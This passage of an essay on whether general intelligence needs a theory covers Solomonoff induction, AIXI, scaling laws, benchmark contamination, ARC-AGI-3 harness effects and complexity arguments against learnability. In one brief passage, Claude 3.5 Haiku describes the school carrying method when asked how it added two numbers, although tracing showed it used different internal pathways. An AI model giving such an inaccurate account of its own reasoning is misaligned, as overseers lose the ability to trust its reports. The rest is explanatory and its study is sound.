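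Roitblat thinks researchers need a theory even to tell whether they have built general intelligence. In one of his examples, the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A program could try every arrangement (a full board has over 12 million), but its failure would show only that this particular board can't be covered. A person may notice that the two missing squares have the same colour and that every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible on this board and on a larger one. Both solvers answer "no", so a test that checks only answers can't show which of them has the more general ability. Roitblat wants a theory of the structures and processes behind the answers. He says that there are many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it, and that he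 doesn't have one either.

The physicist David Deutsch also wants an explanatory theory, and thinks it has to come from philosophy. He argued this in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. His principle about universal computers convinces him that AGI is possible, but he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming one than Turing would have been. He thinks people are distinctive because they create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says they do this by conjecture and criticism, and that a machine for turning rewards and punishments into ideas never could. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) called for AGI to be left free to conjecture.

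In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers quote an argument from Deutsch's full 2012 essay. Programmers asked to write software that can explain dark matter couldn't specify the program by listing the acceptable explanations, because they would already have to know the explanations to write the list. Deutsch says they first have to find out how explanations come about.

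Deutsch's complaint is only partly right. A specification can reward any explanation that fits the data without listing it in advance, just as a locksmith can check that a key opens a lock without knowing the key's shape beforehand. A commenter in the discussion makes much the same point and suggests generating hypotheses at random and checking them. Another replies that nobody would take seriously a Go program that considered every possible sequence of moves. The harder problem is finding good explanations in a reasonable time, and Deutsch's complaint still applies there.

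Deutsch thinks the answer may be close. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea" is missing. But if general intelligence takes four abilities and chimpanzees have three, the genetic difference would contain only the fourth, as one of the commenters points out, and an engineer starting from nothing would need all four.

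Deutsch also denies that people learn by assuming that the future will be like the past. He gives the example that for years every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when one began with 20. Several commenters object that he attacks a crude version of induction and ignores the mathematical version that Hutter's work is based on.

### Solomonoff's theory of prediction

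In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to show that intelligence tests rely on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58.

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the summer workshop that McCarthy had proposed, made the principle exact in the 1960s. His method starts with all the programs for a universal computer, one that can run any program, written as strings of 0s and 1s. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them. It then predicts the next symbol from the outputs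 of the remaining programs, counting each in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/9, or about 89%. If the next symbol is 0, the second program no longer fits the data.

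This answers the calendar example. Someone who had seen only the years 1990 to 1999, and knew nothing about numbers, would have good reason to expect the next year to begin with 19 too. If they had also seen prices, page numbers and house numbers, they would have evidence for a short rule of counting that covers all of them and predicts 2000.

Programs can also compute probabilities, so the method covers random processes. Suppose that a string of bits comes from a probability distribution μ that some program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Write μₜ for the true probability that the bit at step t is a 1, given everything before it, and Mₜ for the probability from Solomonoff's method. Solomonoff proved that

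E[(M₁ − μ₁)² + (M₂ − μ₂)² + (M₃ − μ₃)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer. The sum on the left goes on forever and the right side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 350. Leaving the constant aside, the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than ten percentage points is then under 35,000, in a sequence that never ends.

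The proof depends on the method giving the true distribution μ some weight from the start. That weight is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so the method always assigns the data at least about that fraction of the probability that μ assigns them. Its total log loss in bits therefore exceeds the loss from predicting with μ itself by at most about K(μ). Every wrong forecast adds to this limited excess by an amount at least proportional to the square of the error.

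The bound assumes that μ is computable. It doesn't assume that the bits are independent, that patterns recur or that the process is ergodic, and the probabilities can change over time as long as a program could compute the changes. So non-ergodicity, the core of Landgrebe and Smith's case, doesn't in principle prevent learning. Legg and Hutter point out that standard physics, including chaos and quantum theory, is computable in the relevant sense.

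The bound has three weaknesses, though. If the shortest description of a world is 10¹⁵ bits long, the learner may make a huge number of mistakes before it predicts well. The bound covers only forecasts of what the learner later sees, not what would have happened if it had acted differently. And no program can compute Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem.

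### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure both acting and predicting. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then formalised this definition piece by piece.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when it tosses two coins, and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

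The measure needs a way to compare quick gains with slow ones, because which agent is ahead can depend on when they are compared. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900. To avoid choosing a time limit or a discount rate, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much early rewards count relative to later ones is then part of each environment.

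Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every such environment μ that a program can describe, including random ones. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is again the length of the shortest description of μ. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

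A toy case with three environments and two agents shows how it works. The first environment rewards the agent for pressing a left-hand button, the second for doing the opposite of what it did last time, and the third for winning at chess. One agent, the specialist, plays perfect chess and does nothing else. The other, the learner, keeps track of which actions have earned rewards but plays chess very badly. The description lengths here are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

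| Environment | Bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.1375, about 140 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a simple learning program above IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and they think this ranking is right because Deep Blue fails outside its one domain.

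It is less clear how the score relates to AGI, which is about the range of problems that humans handle. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain specialises in information from the senses, and they wonder whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. Goertzel denies that any single number can capture intelligence, but accepts that skill at achieving goals is one measurable part of it.

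Roitblat has a more basic objection. If intelligence means maximising a quantity, someone has to choose the quantity, and in the problems people face, choosing it is often most of the work. Venice, for example, could build barriers against the sea, raise its buildings, or press for lower carbon emissions, and to compare these options it has to decide what counts as success. Legg and Hutter's agents never have to make that decision, because their reward comes from outside. Legg and Hutter concede that people judge for themselves whether their situation is good or bad, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system. But an agent that did very well across Legg and Hutter's environments would still be useful for problems like Venice's once someone had specified what mattered.

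Legg and Hutter also disagree with Roitblat about whether it matters how a system gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table. Roitblat takes this to show that good answers don't prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" how an agent achieves its results, as long as it achieves them over a huge range of problems. The definition of AGI used here is also based on what a system can do. Roitblat's worry remains serious for real tests, because they are finite and a system can pass one by memorising the answers.

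### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter calls the agent that maximises Υ AIXI. It lives for m turns, and at turn k it chooses its action a by the rule

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where o is an observation, r is a reward, U is the universal computer, and the brackets after each max and Σ give what it ranges over. It is easiest to read from right to left:

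- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for a program q of length ℓ(q), which here represents a possible world. The condition attached to the sum keeps only the worlds that would return exactly what AIXI has already perceived, followed by one imagined future.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in that future, from the present turn to the last.
- Each Σ(or) adds up over everything AIXI might perceive at that turn, so that likelier futures count for more.
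- Each max selects the best action at a later turn, given what AIXI would have perceived by then. The arg max on the left gives the present action that begins the best plan.

The alternation of max and Σ makes AIXI explore when exploring raises its expected total reward. Suppose two possible worlds fit its experience so far. In both, pressing left gives a reward of 0.5. Pressing right gives nothing in world A and 1 in world B, and B's program is two bits longer, so A is four times as likely. With one turn remaining, pressing right has an expected reward of only 0.2, so AIXI presses left. With ten turns remaining, it can try right once and then stick with whichever button is better. That plan has an expected total reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6, against 5 for always pressing left, so AIXI tries right. It does the same whenever more than four turns remain.

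Hutter argues that other features of intelligence, such as creativity and logical reasoning, should emerge from the same rule because they help an agent collect reward. He acknowledges that nobody has yet proved this for most of them.

### Why the definition is not a blueprint

Nobody can run AIXI. In Hutter's words, it is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A program could make successive guesses at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but there would be no general way to tell when it had settled.

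The planning would require too much computation even if someone supplied the weights. An agent with four possible actions and ten possible perceptions per turn has 40²⁰, or about 10³², futures to compare over twenty turns.

Hutter's first remedy was AIXItl, a version that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most time t per turn. It is computable, but its computing time per turn grows roughly as t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, about as long as two lines of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. Hutter calls AIXItl intractable.

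Later approximations were less general. The most successful that Hutter describes is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It uses a restricted family of predictive models from data compression instead of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of comparing them all, using a search method that had worked well in computer Go. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

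These were small games, and they show how building an agent differs from defining one. An engineer who replaces all programs with a manageable family has to decide what kinds of regularity the agent will be able to notice, and AIXI's definition doesn't determine that choice. The guarantees for an agent that considers every computable world also no longer hold once the agent considers only some of them.

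Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games, and he hoped that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW would do it. Three years later, a team at DeepMind, a company Legg had co-founded, reported that a single learning method had mastered many of 49 Atari games and played about as well overall as a professional games tester. The method combined a neural network with Q-learning, a 1980s technique for estimating future reward, and did not use a weighted mixture of programs.

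### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a computer with chess built in, the chess environment in the toy case might take 1 bit to describe, and the other two might take 6 and 8 bits. The specialist would then score 1/2 and the learner 0.9/64 + 0.8/256 ≈ 0.017, so their ranking would reverse.

The choice of universal computer hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictions in the long run. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers changes K by at most the length of that program, and the total error stays finite. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice can affect intelligence scores more. They expected it to make little difference between highly intelligent agents if everyone used a simple reference machine, but they also said that nobody had found an elegant way to choose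 the right one.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the problem was much worse. Add a world C to the earlier example, where pressing left gives a reward of 0.5 but pressing right even once ends all reward forever. If C has a short enough program on the reference machine, AIXI never presses right. It therefore never gets evidence against C and keeps pressing left for life, even if it is in world B and could have received twice the reward. Solomonoff's bound still holds, because AIXI accurately predicts what happens when it presses left. Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen reference machine can trap AIXI in almost any computable habit in this way, as long as the habit keeps producing some reward. They also proved that such a machine can give a dull agent a score close to the maximum.

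Hutter had counted it among AIXI's merits that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent has this property, because for any way of behaving there is a computable environment that rewards exactly that behaviour. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine, though it may still serve as a standard of comparison.

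It is reasonable to reject a machine with such a world built in as contrived, but that requires a judgement about which worlds are plausible, and the formula was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. People and animals get their starting assumptions from evolution, and engineers put theirs into architectures and training data.

### An agent outside its own world

In AIXI's rule, the world is a program that takes in actions and returns perceptions. AIXI's own computation is not part of that program, but any real agent runs on hardware that the rest of the world can heat, cut off from power or damage.

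Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery. He asks whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. The robot could learn from experience that damage to an arm lowers its reward, because it would still receive rewards afterwards, but it couldn't learn this way what follows the destruction of its computer, because it would then receive nothing. It might generalise from lesser injuries, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it would do so in time.

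AIXI also can't correctly represent itself as part of the world, or represent a second AIXI it interacts with. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of those worlds contains an exact copy of it.

Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2025 in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent predicts its own future actions as well as its perceptions, so it treats itself as an uncertain part of the universe. They show that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another, which lets them cooperate in ways that agents modelled as outside their world can't. This is a better specification for agents that share a world, but it still starts from Solomonoff's weights, so it doesn't help anyone write a program that would run.

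### Did the theory help to build today's systems?

The best evidence that the definition helped concerns text. A good predictor can compress text, because a symbol it gives probability p takes only about log₂(1/p) bits to store. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's ability to guess the next letter corresponded to about 1 bit. They reasoned that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well would be able to predict likely replies, and could therefore pass for a person in conversation. Hutter had already launched a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. Developers later trained language models to predict text, and the models learned to converse.

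The theory and the Atari work also share researchers. Legg worked on universal intelligence before going to DeepMind, and both he and Veness co-authored the Atari work.

But neither fact shows that the builders needed the theory. Claude Shannon was measuring how well people predict English text around 1950, before Solomonoff had published anything on induction. Legg and Hutter were unsure that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Someone can also believe a theory and still build things by other means, and the Atari system's components came from outside the theory.

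Theoretical work also borrowed from existing AI research. Legg and Hutter took their scheme of actions, observations and rewards from the established field of reinforcement learning, and the search method in MC-AIXI-CTW came from computer Go. Goertzel, who favours theory, says the more common approach is to build ever more powerful learning systems, see what they can do and explain the results afterwards. He says genetic algorithms, which copy natural selection, began with an analogy to biology that led to successful experiments, and a useful formal theory came only later.

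On this evidence, the formal theory gave some researchers reason to expect that prediction and reward would lead to general abilities, and it may have encouraged them to persist. But there is little sign that anyone derived the design of a leading system from it.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

A specification is not enough to build AGI. Once the reference machine is fixed, AIXI is about as complete as a specification can be, but after more than two decades, the algorithms based directly on it have solved only small problems.

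No one has shown that building general intelligence requires a mathematical definition of it. Human intelligence arose without one, but that proves only that nature could do it, given an enormous amount of time. Engineers need some target, such as a training objective or a set of tests, but the target can be partial and they can revise it as they go. Hutter's argument from the history of science supports the weaker claim that a good definition makes progress easier to judge.

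Deutsch and Roitblat want an explanation of how a mind with limited time arrives at a good idea without trying all the bad ones. AIXI doesn't supply one, because it tries everything. Goertzel concedes that no existing theory can guide the design of an AGI as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. If AGI requires an explanatory theory of that sort, the theory is still missing. Whether AGI requires one depends on how far training and evolution can get without it.

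## Can training or evolution produce general intelligence that nobody can explain?

Large language models are the best test so far of whether general abilities need a theory behind them. Engineers can train one to draft a contract or translate Finnish without a theory of language. People disagree about how significant these abilities are and whether more of the same training could lead to AGI.

### One training step with numbers

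Imagine a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose one job is to decide whether "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" or "moon". It turns the text into two numbers, say x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and gives "mat" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both weights start at 0, so z = 0 and p = 0.5. The next word in the training text is "mat". The error is −ln p = 0.693, and it would be 0 if the model had given the right word a probability of 1. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight as (p − 1) × x, which is −0.5 for w₁ and −1 for w₂. Raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising w₂ would reduce it twice as fast. With a step size of 0.1, the update rule subtracts a tenth of each slope, so w₁ becomes 0.05 and w₂ becomes 0.1. Now z = 0.25, p ≈ 0.56 and the error has fallen to about 0.576, so the model is slightly better at predicting this sentence.

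OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has many layers of arithmetic between the text and the probabilities. The training program works backwards through these layers to calculate how changing each weight would affect the prediction error, and each update has the same form. The procedure contains no rules for grammar or multiplication. Different batches of text change the weights in different directions, and the changes that last are mostly those that improve predictions on many batches.

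An engineer can check every step and still not know why the finished model gets a particular sum right. Researchers can sometimes find out afterwards. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the answer, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. The team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. These findings are pieces of an explanatory theory, but nobody needed them to produce the model's ability to add.

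### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument for this approach. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers on a typical project treat the available computing power as fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps for a while. Then computers improve, and a simpler method that can use the extra power works better.

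Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, because they had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. He also thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

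On this view, someone has to describe the learning method exactly, but not what it learns. Landgrebe and Smith also think that the mind is too complex to describe, and they conclude that no machine can have one. The two sides differ over whether a learning process can pick up something its designers couldn't have written down. AlphaGo showed that it can in narrow domains.

The Bitter Lesson generalises from past successes, and those successes included some human design. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left-hand corner of an image as in the right. Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear case of his lesson. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that he expected systems that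 learn from experience to overtake them.

### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its data and the computing power they use. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version of the curve in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

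N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average error per token, measured as −ln p, as in the two-weight model. The error approaches 1.69 but never falls below it, because text is partly unpredictable. (Other researchers later revised the constants but kept the form.)

With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much computing power and reduces the error to 1.81. The model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%, and the gap above 1.69 halves. Each further halving of the gap takes roughly another hundredfold increase in computing power, which helps explain why Bennett stressed the word "eventually" when he granted that scale would work.

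The formula is a predictive model in the sense used here, but it predicts only an AI model's average error. A company can use it to forecast that error before paying to train the model. It doesn't predict whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or notice that a customer is lying, and nobody has derived those abilities from the error. It also leaves out the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*, OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e^L, so in the example above it falls from about 6.9 to 6.1. It is limited as a measure of general intelligence for the same reason, since someone still has to find out what a model with a perplexity of 6.1 can do.

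### Has training already produced AGI?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They hold that general intelligence requires competence across many domains but not perfection or mastery of everything, which no human has. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without examining brains, and Chen and his colleagues think people should judge machines the same way. Their evidence includes a 2025 experiment in which people held text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

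If they are right, the answer to this section's question is yes, because nobody can explain how those models work. But other researchers set a higher standard. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at 57% overall and at zero for storing new long-term memories. Chen and his colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia may still be intelligent, but such a person would struggle in most jobs that take more than an afternoon to learn. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how machines handle unfamiliar problems, released a test in March 2026 that people could solve but on which every leading model scored below 1%. By the definition used here, which requires the ability to handle about the human range of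 problems, the February claim was premature.

### What the audits found

Landgrebe and Smith think the test scores themselves deserve little trust. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. Developers usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best models solved about 80% of them.

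In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those results. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions had been in their training data.

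Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, so if all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that SWE-bench Verified overstated what models could do, which the evidence of leaks supports but the evidence of broken tests doesn't.

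They then cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder replacement designed to resist leaks, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025. They concede that some of the drop from over 70% reflects harder tasks. The 23% figure is out of date, since OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, three months after the release. But both figures come from the part of SWE-bench Pro that uses public code, so leaks could have contributed to the rise. OpenAI has since found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If those tasks reject correct answers, an honest expert would score about 70%, and a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither version of SWE-bench is now good evidence for or against general ability.

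Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other ways of testing models. When researchers hid wrong answer options from a multiple-choice test, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test before. When one model grades another, it tends to favour long answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous replies, some companies privately tried many variants of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good variants, each with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will on average be almost 19 points too high. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

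They also predict that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material that models haven't trained on, the results will show that machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training data.

### Games that the models had not seen

ARC-AGI-3, the test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, comes close to what they ask for. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on its earlier puzzles, gives overfitting and leaked data as the reasons for this kind of secrecy.

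The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level, so trying everything earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more.

The best score in the first results was 0.37%, later revised to 0.50%. By July the record was 30.2%, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory, and the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next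 and condenses long histories.

This difference shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra got 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

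The low scores may have been misleading too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. This help seems fair, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It's different from a harness built for one game. The Decoder reported that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

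By November 2026 the top models had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on the test. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that its rankings accept results from either harness, so these scores can't safely be compared with the 62.7%.

A system can score perfectly on these games without being able to do everything people do. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupts long tasks with strange questions and repeats steps in loops. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of programming ability. Success in one format may not carry over to another. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original, static ARC-AGI puzzles but 2.55% on the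 games.

Some people also suspect that companies train models on this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't establish whether Anthropic did that.

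Such practice would make the results less impressive, but Landgrebe and Smith's prediction would still fail. The official games were new to the models, which learned the rules by playing. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and wrote itself compact descriptions of how each game worked. Landgrebe and Smith's best reply would be that each game is itself a logic system, a program with fixed rules, whereas a marriage or a labour dispute isn't. That would be a fair limit on the evidence, but it replaces the claim that machines can't deal with anything new with the claim that they can't deal with new situations that lack fixed rules, which needs its own tests.

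### Mathematics without an answer key

An unsolved mathematical problem is an even better safeguard against leaks, because nobody has written the answer down. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and lines in which removing any single line never disconnects points that were connected. The conjecture is that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a triangle, for instance, the collection is the loop around its three sides, taken twice. The hard part is proving this for every such network.

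A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist, though it may have combined published techniques, as mathematicians do. The claim comes from the company that sells the model, but other people can check a written proof without trusting the company or the model.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43 between the two results. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so a solution to an open conjecture is stronger evidence than a high score on this test.

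Mathematics is a favourable field for machines because proofs have a definite standard of correctness. Roitblat would call problems with such a standard well structured. Choosing which questions to ask and inventing useful concepts are less well structured. thezvi mentions a recent OpenAI paper that may count as building a theory rather than solving an existing problem, but a dispute over what it should have cited makes that hard to judge.

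### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have proved that training can't reach human-like intelligence in any feasible amount of time. If the proof is correct, test scores don't matter much. The researchers call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows extremely fast with its size. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 100.

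They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions and access to as many examples of human behaviour as she can use. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

where B contains all possible behaviours and Bₛ contains those that suit the situation. The fraction is what random guessing would achieve, and ε is a small improvement on it. If 4 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, guessing succeeds 4% of the time, so with ε at one percentage point the program needs to succeed only 5% of the time. This looks far easier than building AGI.

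The proof connects this task to a problem that mathematicians already knew was hard. In that problem, someone gets a supply of strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program always predicts the label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

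Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works on any source of examples. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, runs her method, and tests the resulting program on new strings. The program will do better than chance if and only if a perfect predictor exists. Her method would then solve the hard problem quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such method exists.

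Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that this reasoning works for a method that can learn from any source. But Dr Ingenia only needed to learn from human behaviour. A method might work on people and fail on the strange strings in the hard problem, and then the proof would reach no contradiction. Human behaviour is highly structured. If the examples are chess moves, for instance, the rules exclude nearly everything.

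He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with a simpler task, learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey. The same steps would "prove" that this task is intractable, since they never use any fact about people. Yet a beginner could write a program that learns it in seconds, so there must be a mistake in the step from the theorem to the conclusion about AGI.

Van Rooij and colleagues showed that every feasible learning method fails on some source of examples. This was already well known, and cryptographers rely on it when they design codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key. But a problem that is hard in general can still have many easy cases. For example, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is hard in general, but mathematicians found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points in 2006.

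Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to do mathematics with it, and accounting for inductive biases, a learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Someone repairing it might also single out a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a code, such as following arbitrary algorithms with pen and paper. But the task becomes easier if the training data include the written working, and if someone deliberately removes that working, a failure to learn the task shows little about intelligence.

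Children must have suitable biases, since they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. It is still unknown whether engineers can find biases good enough for a machine, and the proof does not address this question.

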